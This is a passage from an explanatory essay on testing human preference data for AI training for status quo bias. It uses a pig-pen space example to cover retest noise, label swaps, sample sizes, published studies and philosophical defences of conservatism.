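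Here, stating the track record removed 0.5 points of the gap, which probably came from respondents assuming that an old rule must have worked. The remaining 0.3 points are better evidence of longevity bias, but they aren't conclusive. Some harms take decades to appear, so a 60-year-old rule has had time to reveal them, while two years of inspections can't rule them out. Telling respondents that independent experts had looked for long-term harms under both rules and found none would remove most of that doubt.

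The survey should include the same comparison with a minimum of 1.00. If age raises the rating of both rules, respondents are favoring rules for being old. If it raises only the rating of the 0.65 rule, they may be judging that rule by the standards of 60 years ago, when they think small pens were normal. In either case, the developer should calculate the gap separately for people who resist change and people who welcome it before deciding that a small gap is harmless.

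## Separating bias from noise and changed minds in preference data

A respondent might support 0.65 square metres per pig when she reads that this is the law, and 1.00 two weeks later when she reads that 1.00 is the law. She may favour whatever the law is, but she may also have learned more about pigs in the meantime, or have had no firm view and answered almost at random both times. To tell these explanations apart, a developer needs to know how often people change their answers when the question stays the same.

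### Choosing between kidney patients

People change their answers to moral questions fairly often, as Keswani, Cousins and colleagues found in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on AI. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and sessions were up to three days apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the details and the patients' positions in a new random order so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

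People departed from their own usual choice in 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the comparison. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight details favoured the same patient. People who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent, so haste can't fully explain the inconsistency.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Some people relied on fewer details as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each detail. The choices alone don't show whether these people were reconsidering or answering carelessly.

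Unstable answers were harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. For a language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. Predictions for the least stable group also tended to get worse with time since training. Status quo bias did not cause this instability, because neither patient was the existing choice.

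Answers can change within minutes, too. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026), Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight published political science studies in which people choose between two options, such as electoral candidates, that differ in several ways. When people saw the same pair again moments later, they made the same choice only about 75% of the time.

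### Subtracting the ordinary rate of change

Suppose everyone answers the pig-space question twice, two weeks apart. A random half get the same version both times, and 20% of them change their answer. The other half get one version that says 0.65 is the law and one that says 1.00 is the law, in random order, and 30% of them change their answer. About 20% of this second group would probably have changed anyway, so only the extra 10 percentage points can count as evidence that labeling a different number as the law mattered.

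Changed answers are evidence of status quo bias only if they lean towards the existing option. Suppose two versions of a question offer the same two figures but swap which one is the current legal figure. Someone who changes her answer between the versions has either chosen the legal figure both times or rejected it both times. Random changes should produce equal numbers of each.

| Out of 100 people who see both versions | Random changes only | Extra changes, leaning towards the law | Extra changes, no lean |
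|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the legal figure both times | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Reject the legal figure both times | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Total who change their answer | 20 | 30 | 30 |

In the last column, the label affects people's answers but doesn't favour the existing figure on average. It may attract some people and repel others, as the age of a rule can, or it may confuse them.

Researchers testing for a bias sometimes forget to count the people whose answers shift in the opposite direction. Aczel and colleagues criticise a test of the sunk cost fallacy that asks people whether they would keep watching a bad film if they had paid for it, and whether they would if it were free. People are scored as biased if they would keep watching only the film they had paid for. The scoring leaves out people who would keep watching only the free one, although their number suggests how many of the "biased" answers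 were random.

Randomizing the order of the versions accounts for changed minds. Suppose a news report persuades 8 in 100 people to switch from 0.65 to 1.00 between the two surveys. Those who saw the 0.65 law first will seem to follow the law, and those who saw the 1.00 law first will seem to reject it, so the two groups' changes cancel out on average.

People in the control group may recognise an exact repeat and answer from memory, which would make the ordinary rate of change look too low. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the country's main export, would make the repeat about as hard to recognise as the version with the other law.

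The two rates must also measure the same thing. Keswani and colleagues counted how often a person's answers departed from their usual choice. If 20% of a person's answers depart from it, two answers picked at random will differ about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. A developer who compared the 30% in the pig survey with a 20% departure rate, instead of the equivalent 32%, would wrongly see an excess.

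Subtraction can also understate the effect on people who waver. Suppose a respondent picks the legal figure 70% of the time, whichever figure it is. If she sees the same version twice, her answers differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If she sees both versions, they differ 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, an excess of 16 points. But she chooses the legal figure both times in 49% of cases and rejects it both times in 9%. The difference between these rates, her lean, is 40 points, which is the label's true effect on her. A developer can therefore use the excess to check whether noise alone explains the changed answers, and the lean to measure the label's effect.

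### Separate groups or the same people twice

Comparing separate groups doesn't require a retest control. Suppose one group reads that 0.65 is the law and another reads that 1.00 is, and 60% of the first group choose 0.65, compared with 50% of the second. Random answers are equally common in both groups, so they can't explain the difference, apart from sampling error. But the 10-point difference is an average, so we can't tell from it whose answers the label changed.

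Noise makes the average effect look smaller. Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a true preference and sometimes reports the opposite by mistake. If people give the same answer to a repeated question 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, about 15% of answers are mistaken. A true difference of 10 points between groups then shrinks to about 7, because mistakes pull both results towards 50%. *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a guide to the projoint software for correcting this, warns that uncorrected results can falsely suggest that people are indifferent. One repeated question is enough to estimate the size of the correction.

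Asking the same people twice can help to identify which individuals have a status quo bias, but a single pair of answers is weak evidence. In the middle column of results in the table, 20 people choose the legal figure both times, and about 10 of them would have done so by chance. More pairs of questions give stronger evidence. Someone who chooses the legal figure both times by chance in 10% of pairs has less than a 1% chance of doing so in at least three pairs out of five. But someone who tosses a coin for every answer has about a 10% chance, so the developer also needs to know how consistently each person answers when the question is repeated unchanged.

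Asking a person both versions of a question creates a further problem, because the first answer can become the status quo for the second. Aczel and colleagues point out that this can happen when the neutral version comes first. Someone who chose 1.00 before reading about any law may stick to it after learning that the law requires 0.65. If the version with the law comes first, she may still be thinking of that law when she reaches the neutral one. Researchers try to prevent both effects by placing the two versions far apart in a questionnaire or leaving a week between them.

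As with the reversal test, a developer can check whether first answers influenced second ones by comparing the two groups' first answers. If these differ by 20 points but the paired answers lean towards the law by only 5, the first answers have probably influenced the second.

### How many respondents

The number of people needed in each of two separate groups is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

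p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that the developer expects to choose 0.65. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. For shares of 55% and 45%, n is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 per group. A third group without a label brings the total to about 1,170. If noise of the kind Clayton and colleagues found shrinks the difference from 10 points to 7, each group needs about 780 people. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 1,560 per group.

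Asking each person twice requires fewer people. If 20% choose the legal figure both times and 10% reject it both times, about 235 people are enough to detect the lean toward the legal figure. Together, these people make up the 30% who change their answers. Showing that this rate is higher than the control group's 20% requires about 290 people in each half of the sample.

Many experiments are much smaller. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, calculated that they needed about 42 people per group to detect a medium-sized effect in a set of label swaps and framing experiments run by a chatbot. When opinion is evenly divided, a medium-sized effect is a difference of about 30 percentage points. A negative result from groups of 42 would not rule out a 10-point effect.

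### Data in which nobody randomised anything

Most existing preference data comes from systems in which nobody deliberately varied the status quo, but some things may still vary by accident. If the software shuffled each pair of replies, a developer can check whether people tend to choose the first one. Some people also happen to judge the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM data for such cases. In about 20% of 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a chatbot's standard greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

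Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. They attribute the difference to the wording. That may be right, but nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so we don't know how much ratings ordinarily change when the wording stays the same and can't subtract that change. The 0 could also have been a slip.

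Wording that users choose themselves is even harder to interpret. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the law should "finally" give pigs more room probably already wants that, so her vote for a reply recommending 1.00 is poor evidence that the word influenced her. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists this kind of confounding as a persistent problem in learning from preference data and recommends targeted interventions to overcome it.

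Comparing countries has the same weakness. People who live under a stricter pig-space rule may support it because it is their law, or their country may have adopted it because people there already cared more about pigs. A change in the law is more informative. Suppose support for 1.00 rises from 40% to 55% in a country that adopts it, and from 40% to 45% in similar countries that don't. If support would have risen by the same amount everywhere without the new law, the law accounts for about 10 points of the rise. Some of those 10 points could still come from people who changed their minds after seeing that farmers coped.

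If the status quo never varies, even a much larger dataset can't separate k from d. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a different kind of bias. In its model, a person repeatedly chooses between options that can succeed or fail, and an observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the person mistakes one failure in five for a success. She treats it exactly as an unbiased person would treat an option that succeeds 60% of the time. If her bias is fixed and affects every option in this way, the observer can't distinguish her from that unbiased person, however many choices they see.

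An observer who can intervene may do better than one who only watches. People with confirmation bias discount results that contradict their beliefs, so if the observer makes a favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person will give it up while a strongly biased one will keep choosing it. But Biechy and colleagues show that the same intervention reveals nothing about some fixed biases. An intervention has to change something the bias depends on, which for status quo bias is people's belief about what already exists.

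### What researchers have tested so far

No published study seems to have tested for status quo bias in data collected to train an AI system. Ghafouri and colleagues examined real data for inconsistency, but not for a preference for existing practices. They add that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wording or timing records needed even for their own checks.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) simulated biased training data. They took questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of cognitive bias and created labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these labels in the usual way gave the unbiased answer only 1.8% of the time. They then had another language model judge how likely each label was to reflect a bias, and gave suspect labels less weight in training, which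 raised the figure to 67.6%. The method worked only for biases that the judge could recognise, with almost no improvement for the four kinds on which its accuracy was below 55%. Their questions also had known unbiased answers. Because the pig-space question has none, a developer couldn't easily check whether the judge was right to give less weight to a vote for 0.65.

Lack of access is probably one reason for the gap. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model has yet been released with fully open human preference data. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public reports since 2017 and concluded that outsiders get too little information about this kind of training to assess how well it handles differences in people's values. For now, developers are best placed to run such a test, since they can add label swaps and repeated questions to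 their own data collection.

### When everyone lives under the same practice

Some practices are so widespread that no natural comparison group exists. Every EU country allows farmers to slaughter pigs for food. A European who finds this acceptable may have thought about it carefully, or may accept it because it has always been normal. No group of Europeans has grown up under a ban, so recruiting more people or repeating the question wouldn't show which explanation is right.

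A bias that everyone shares looks like agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers often remove or give less weight to items on which people disagree. This could remove a contested judgment about 0.65 or 1.00 while keeping one that people share only because they all live under the same practice.

A developer can still vary the status quo in a hypothetical case. The survey could describe a country that banned the slaughter of pigs 60 years ago and ask whether it should lift the ban. If people who accept slaughter in their own country would keep the ban there, their views depend on which policy is already in place, though perhaps only because changing it would be disruptive. If they would lift the ban, they may be applying a considered principle, or they may be judging the invented country by the customs of their own.

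### Language models as trial respondents

A language model can't supply the missing comparison group, because it learned from text written by people who lived under the same practices. It could still be a cheap way to try out survey questions if it predicted how people respond to a status quo label.

Pilli and Nallur tested this with a three-group label swap in which a chatbot presented the budget, investment and job scenarios to 1,100 people. People showed status quo bias in the budget and job scenarios but not in the investment one. Doing a demanding task beforehand did not strengthen the bias. Pilli and Nallur then gave language models each person's demographic details and earlier conversation, and asked the models to answer as that person.

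They report the effect of the label as Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two percentages. The table converts their results into percentages for people who had done a simple task first, on the assumption that the two labelled groups were equally far from 50%.

| Scenario | Gap among people | GPT-4.1, minimal instructions | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 38 points | 68 points | 98 points |
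| Investments | 4 points | 7 points | 98 points |
| Jobs | 23 points | 98 points | 89 points |

With minimal instructions, GPT-4.1 showed a bias in the same scenarios as people, but the size of the bias was far off. When told to be biased, it also showed a very large effect in the investment scenario, where people showed almost none. A companion paper, Pilli and Nallur's *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), concludes that the models reproduced human biases "with precision", but this is hard to reconcile with the results from the job scenario.

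Predictions for individuals were no better. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted 72% of choices in the budget scenario and 76% in the investment scenario, but only 53% in the job scenario, where random guessing would get 50%. Replacing people's replies in the earlier conversation with random text hardly changed its accuracy, so it seems to have got little useful information about each person from those replies.

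Newer models won't necessarily do better. Across all six scenarios in the study, three of which concerned framing, GPT-4.1 was right in 9 of 12 cases about whether people showed a bias, and the later GPT-5 was right in only 4. The scenarios are also well known, so the models' training data may include descriptions of the original experiments, but it is unlikely to include an experiment on how much space pigs need.

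A model's answers are therefore a poor basis for planning a survey. Detecting the 23-point gap that people showed in the job scenario takes about 70 respondents per group, while a developer who planned around GPT-4.1's 98-point gap might recruit only a handful. A model might still help find ambiguous wording, but measuring how strongly a label affects people requires testing it on people.

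## Whether a flagged judgment should be corrected

Suppose a developer has run the label swap on enough people to rule out noise. As in the earlier example, 70% choose 0.65 over 1.00 when told that 0.65 is the law, but only 45% do when told that 1.00 is the law. The developer must decide whether to train on the 70% or another figure.

### From dependence to correction

The argument for correcting the answers has three premises and a conclusion:

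1. Some respondents prefer 0.65 because it is the existing rule.
2. Which rule exists is morally irrelevant to which rule would be better.
3. Judgments that depend on a morally irrelevant factor should carry less weight.
4. So these respondents' preference for 0.65 should carry less weight.

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a research survey posted on an online forum, applies the same kind of argument to many other influences on moral judgment. It concludes only that "for some people, in some cases" moral judgments depend on factors they shouldn't. How worrying this is depends on how many people and cases are affected.

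The label swap supports the first premise, and the other diagnostics can too, but none of them supports the second, which is a moral claim. The second premise is false for Bram, who worries about the cost of rebuilding barns. It is more plausible for Elena, who would defend whatever figure her country's law set.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what the developer wants to know. If the developer wants to predict how people would vote on a proposal to change the law, 70% is the right figure while the law stays at 0.65. An answer that depends on the current law is a problem only if the developer wants to know which rule people think is better in itself, or which rule is actually better.

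Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that 1.00 is better. If a respondent chooses whichever figure is the law, both her answers depend on the label. Giving both less weight leaves her with no clear view, and doesn't make her a supporter of 1.00. Something irrelevant, such as a liking for round numbers, may also influence some people who support 1.00 whatever the law is. A developer who looks for irrelevant influences on only one side will trust the other side too much.

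### Reasons to keep what exists

Some philosophers reject the second premise, at least in some cases. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the left-wing philosopher Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo carved it from a unique material and could destroy it to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view he should refuse, because *David* matters as the particular statue it is, not just for its beauty. Cohen also thinks that things can matter because of their relation to us, as a wedding dress matters to the woman who wore it, and that we should accept some things as given. But he allows that a large enough improvement can outweigh the bias. It might then be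 right to destroy *David*, though we should still regret the loss.

Nebel uses Cohen's view to argue that status quo bias can be rational. In the Bible, God lets Satan destroy Job's family, and later gives Job ten more children. However good the new children are, Job still has reason to wish his first children had lived. The reason is that something valuable was lost, and we can lose only what exists. Nebel doesn't claim that existence is itself a reason to prefer something. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could therefore answer Bostrom and Ord that either change would damage a valuable way of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence might matter more than that damage.

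A critic could reply that a preference for whatever already exists is arbitrary. Nebel compares it with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. His indifference seems arbitrary because nothing about Tuesdays makes pain less bad. To show that status quo bias is arbitrary in the same way, the critic would have to show that nothing about an existing thing gives us a reason to keep it. But that is the second premise itself, so the charge of arbitrariness can't support it.

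Nebel (2021), however, challenges Cohen's own argument in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*. He agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only their value, but denies that this alone makes it wrong to replace them. Suppose someone loses one of Princess Diana's dresses but acquires another that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. Even if she valued the first dress for its own sake, it isn't obvious that she has any special reason for regret.

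Bader, reviewing Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, points out that the bias can also protect mistakes. Suppose a statue is worth 100 points and gets 20 more for existing. The owner should replace it with a statue worth 125, but not with one worth 110. If he wrongly chooses the one worth 110, it then counts for 130 because it exists, so he should no longer replace it with the one worth 125.

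O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that Cohen's examples fit ordinary views of value just as well. It offers a better test, described in Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), that compares two histories. In one, a valuable thing has always existed, and then someone destroys it. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and then lasts forever. People who prefer the second history have some reason to accept Cohen's view. But Quigley doubts that such an abstract preference can explain why nearly everyone shows some loyalty to what they have.

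### Whether this protects the pig-space rule

Cohen's view protects only valuable things. Pugh and colleagues report that he thought justice always overrides the bias. Nebel likewise says his own argument does not support preserving injustice or harm, and that these usually outweigh the good things that come with them. His example, taken from Cohen, is ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. He also warns that people may use the conservative principle as a rationalisation.

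So if keeping a pig in 0.65 square metres wrongs the pig, value conservatism doesn't justify the rule. But respondents disagree about whether it wrongs the pig, and the developer ran the survey partly to learn what they think. The developer can't use this reply to dismiss their answers without taking a side on how people should treat pigs.

A higher minimum seems unlikely to destroy anything valuable. Family farms and local ways of making ham, for example, could survive with fewer pigs in each pen. Cohen wanted to preserve All Souls, his Oxford college, without keeping it exactly as it was. Pugh and colleagues point out that the college has installed plumbing and electricity without losing its identity.

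Two other versions of value conservatism give the existing rule even less support. In his later paper, Nebel limits the conservative attitude to valuable things that can themselves fare well or badly, and bases it on concern for their good. The attitude could therefore apply to a pig but not to a number in a directive. Quigley bases conservatism on people's attachments, and argues that some loyalty to what we have is justified because people who always seek something better may be less happy. This might justify Elena's loyalty to her country's farms as far as her own life is concerned, but it doesn't address the harm to the pigs, who don't share any contentment it brings her.

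Disliking existing evils too much would also be a mistake. Bader asks why existing bad things don't deserve extra hostility if existing good things deserve extra protection. Suppose a bad practice is worth −10 and loses another 5 points for existing. Replacing it with a worse practice, worth −14, then looks like an improvement, because −14 is better than −15. Once the new practice exists, it counts as −19, so replacing it with one worth −18 looks like an improvement too. A developer who discounts every defence of an existing practice because the practice seems bad risks accepting a similar series of worse replacements.

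### Survival as evidence

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, gave a different reason for respecting established practices. He thought that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have learned over centuries. A modern follower of Burke would treat a practice's survival as evidence that it works, perhaps for reasons nobody can state, but needn't think that existence adds any value.

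*Conservatism, Epistemology and Value* (O'Hara, 2016) defends a conservatism of this kind based on scepticism about how much we know. It is an attitude to change and doesn't require a separate set of conservative values. Someone who holds it could care as much about pigs as any campaigner for a higher minimum and still worry that the campaigner has overlooked something.

*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* makes a similar argument against the reversal test. It says that keeping things as they are is usually safer when people can't foresee the indirect effects of a change, and that evolution may have made us uneasy about change for that reason. The value of an old practice may become clear only after people abolish it. It also isn't obvious which side should have to prove its case. Someone who opposes both increasing and decreasing something, and can't explain why, may be relying on experience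 that no single person could put into words.

This is a serious objection to treating a failure to explain oneself as proof of error, but a much weaker defence of 0.65. The figure dates from 1991, so it has been tested for far less time than an ancient custom, and the pigs had no say in keeping it. The essay also describes the bias as favouring slow change over rapid change, so a follower could consistently support a cautious rise to 0.75.

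Double counting is also a problem. If 1,000 respondents support 0.65 only because the rule has lasted since 1991, their votes contain one piece of evidence, but a reward model would count it 1,000 times. The developer would get a more accurate result by telling all respondents how long the rule has lasted and what happened under it, then asking them to judge the rule on everything else they know.

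### What people would want after reflection

A developer might hope to avoid these disputes by training on what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly. Philosophers call such preferences idealised. For example, someone who drinks a lot of coffee might want less if she knew more about its effects.

Nebel argues that this doesn't show that status quo bias is irrational. Information helps when people keep the status quo only because they know less about the alternatives, but experiments have also found the bias where people seem to know every option equally well. If the pig survey gave everyone complete information about injuries, sleep and the price of pork, Dirk might form a view. Bram would still want to avoid the cost of rebuilding barns, and Elena might still defend her country's law.

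The developer could then stipulate that the idealised respondents don't know which rule exists. They couldn't favour the existing rule, but the result would be trivial because the stipulation guarantees it. Nebel compares this with John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents. Rawls recognised that treating talents as irrelevant is itself a moral claim. Similarly, defining the coffee drinker's ideal self as someone who doesn't drink coffee wouldn't explain why her habit would be irrational.

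The same thing can happen in an instruction to a language model. Suppose a developer asks a model to predict what each respondent would say after careful reflection, "ignoring which rule is now in force". If the predicted share for 0.65 falls from 70% to 58%, this doesn't show that reflection weakens support for the existing rule, because the developer wrote the second premise into the instruction.

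To see how much the instruction matters, the developer could make two sets of predictions. Both would add all the relevant facts, but the first would keep the information about which rule is the law and the second would remove it. If the share falls to 66% in the first and 58% in the second, the eight-point difference comes from the developer's moral assumption. Both figures would still be guesses, since none of the respondents has done the reflecting.

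People who live under bad conditions may come to want only what they can get, which is a strong reason to idealise their preferences. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a dominated housewife who has adjusted her desires to her situation. The philosopher Dale Dorsey attributes such preferences to status quo bias and proposes that whether one outcome is better for someone than another can't depend on which is more likely to happen. Nebel replies that this principle is too strong, since it would also rule out counting transition costs. In his view, the housewife has good reason not to want to be dominated because of what domination is like. A developer who wants to discount her answer therefore needs a view about domination, which a test for status quo bias can't provide.

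### Six responses to a flag

A developer can respond to flagged answers in at least six ways. Each rests on a moral assumption and could replace a bias towards the existing rule with a bias towards novelty.

| Response | Moral assumption | How it could favour novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | A judgment that depends on the status quo tells us nothing about what is right | Mostly defenders of the existing rule lose their votes |
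| Average the versions | It doesn't matter which rule people really live under | The real costs of leaving the present rule cancel out |
| Estimate the effect and subtract it | The whole effect is a mistake | An overestimate turns support for the present rule into opposition |
| Ask for reasons | People should be able to state a good reason | Supporters of change don't have to explain themselves |
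| Ask again after discussion | Later judgments are better than first ones | Only defenders of the present rule get a chance to change sides |
| Keep the answer and record the uncertainty | Developers shouldn't overrule people on a disputed moral question | Training gives uncertain answers less weight, which partly drops them |

Dropping flagged answers is the crudest response, especially after a reversal test. Suppose that, of 100 people, 50 reject both more and less space, 30 want more and 20 want less. In a vote between the existing minimum of 0.65 and a higher one of 0.75, the existing minimum wins by 70 to 30. If the developer drops the 50 people who rejected both changes, the higher minimum wins by 30 to 20. The reversal test can't flag people who wanted more space just because the idea was new, so their votes would still count.

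Using a label swap to decide whom to drop is fairer, provided that each person has answered both versions. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 always choose 0.65, 30 always choose 1.00 and 25 choose whichever is labelled as the law. When 0.65 has that label, dropping the 25 reduces its support from 70% to 60%.

Averaging the two labelled groups gives 57.5%. This average suits deciding what a country with no pig barns should require. It is a poor guide to whether an existing European country should change its law, because farmers there have already built barns for 0.65. The average gives equal weight to Bram's worry about leaving 0.65, which concerns actual barns, and his worry about leaving 1.00, which concerns imaginary ones.

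Subtracting the estimated label effect, k, gives almost the same result, 58%. But estimates of k from small surveys are unreliable. If the developer's estimate were 0.90 instead of 0.52, subtracting it would reduce the difference in reward from 0.85 to −0.05, and the reward model would score 1.00 slightly higher.

The developer could instead subtract only the part of the effect that seems unjustified. Suppose k falls to 0.25 when respondents are told that all the barns are due for replacement. The rest of k probably came from rebuilding costs, which matter to a real decision. Subtracting only the 0.25 leaves a difference of 0.60, or about 65% support for 0.65. This still assumes that the 0.25 doesn't reflect a good reason, such as justified trust in the people who made the law.

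Asking for reasons would let Bram explain himself, but it would favour confident speakers over people like Anna, who may explain a considered view poorly. Someone who supports 1.00 because "pigs deserve better" hasn't explained why 1.00 is better than 0.80, so the developer should ask both sides the same question. The developer should also replace the figures with letters, so that the people scoring the reasons don't know which rule each reason supports.

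The developer should be equally even-handed when asking people again after a discussion. Suppose 20 people in 100 would change their answer if simply asked again, ten in each direction. If the developer asks only the 70 who chose 0.65, ten will switch to 1.00 and nobody will switch back, so the result becomes 60 to 40 even if the discussion persuaded no one. Asking all 100 would leave it at 70 to 30. The discussion should also include the best arguments for the existing rule, because a session built around the reversal test would put pressure on only one side.

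Keeping the answers preserves the most information, as long as the developer also records what each respondent read about the law. A reward model could then learn how support for each figure depends on the law, and its predictions would change if the EU raised its minimum. But an assistant trained this way would tend to defend whatever law was in force. That may be tolerable in a dispute about barn sizes, but in a society where slavery was legal, the assistant could defend it.

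The best choice depends on what a user asks the assistant. If she asks whether a country should raise its legal minimum space per pig next year, Bram's answer should count in full. If she asks how much room a pig needs, the developer should replace his original answer with the one he gives when told to assume that rebuilding is free. In both cases, the developer should record Dirk's answer as "no view". Anna's and Chiara's answers don't depend on the law, so this argument gives no reason to change them.

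Elena's answer is the only one of the five that the developer would discount because of the second premise. There is a good case for discounting it, but that is a moral judgment. The developer should publish that judgment and report the results both with and without her answer.
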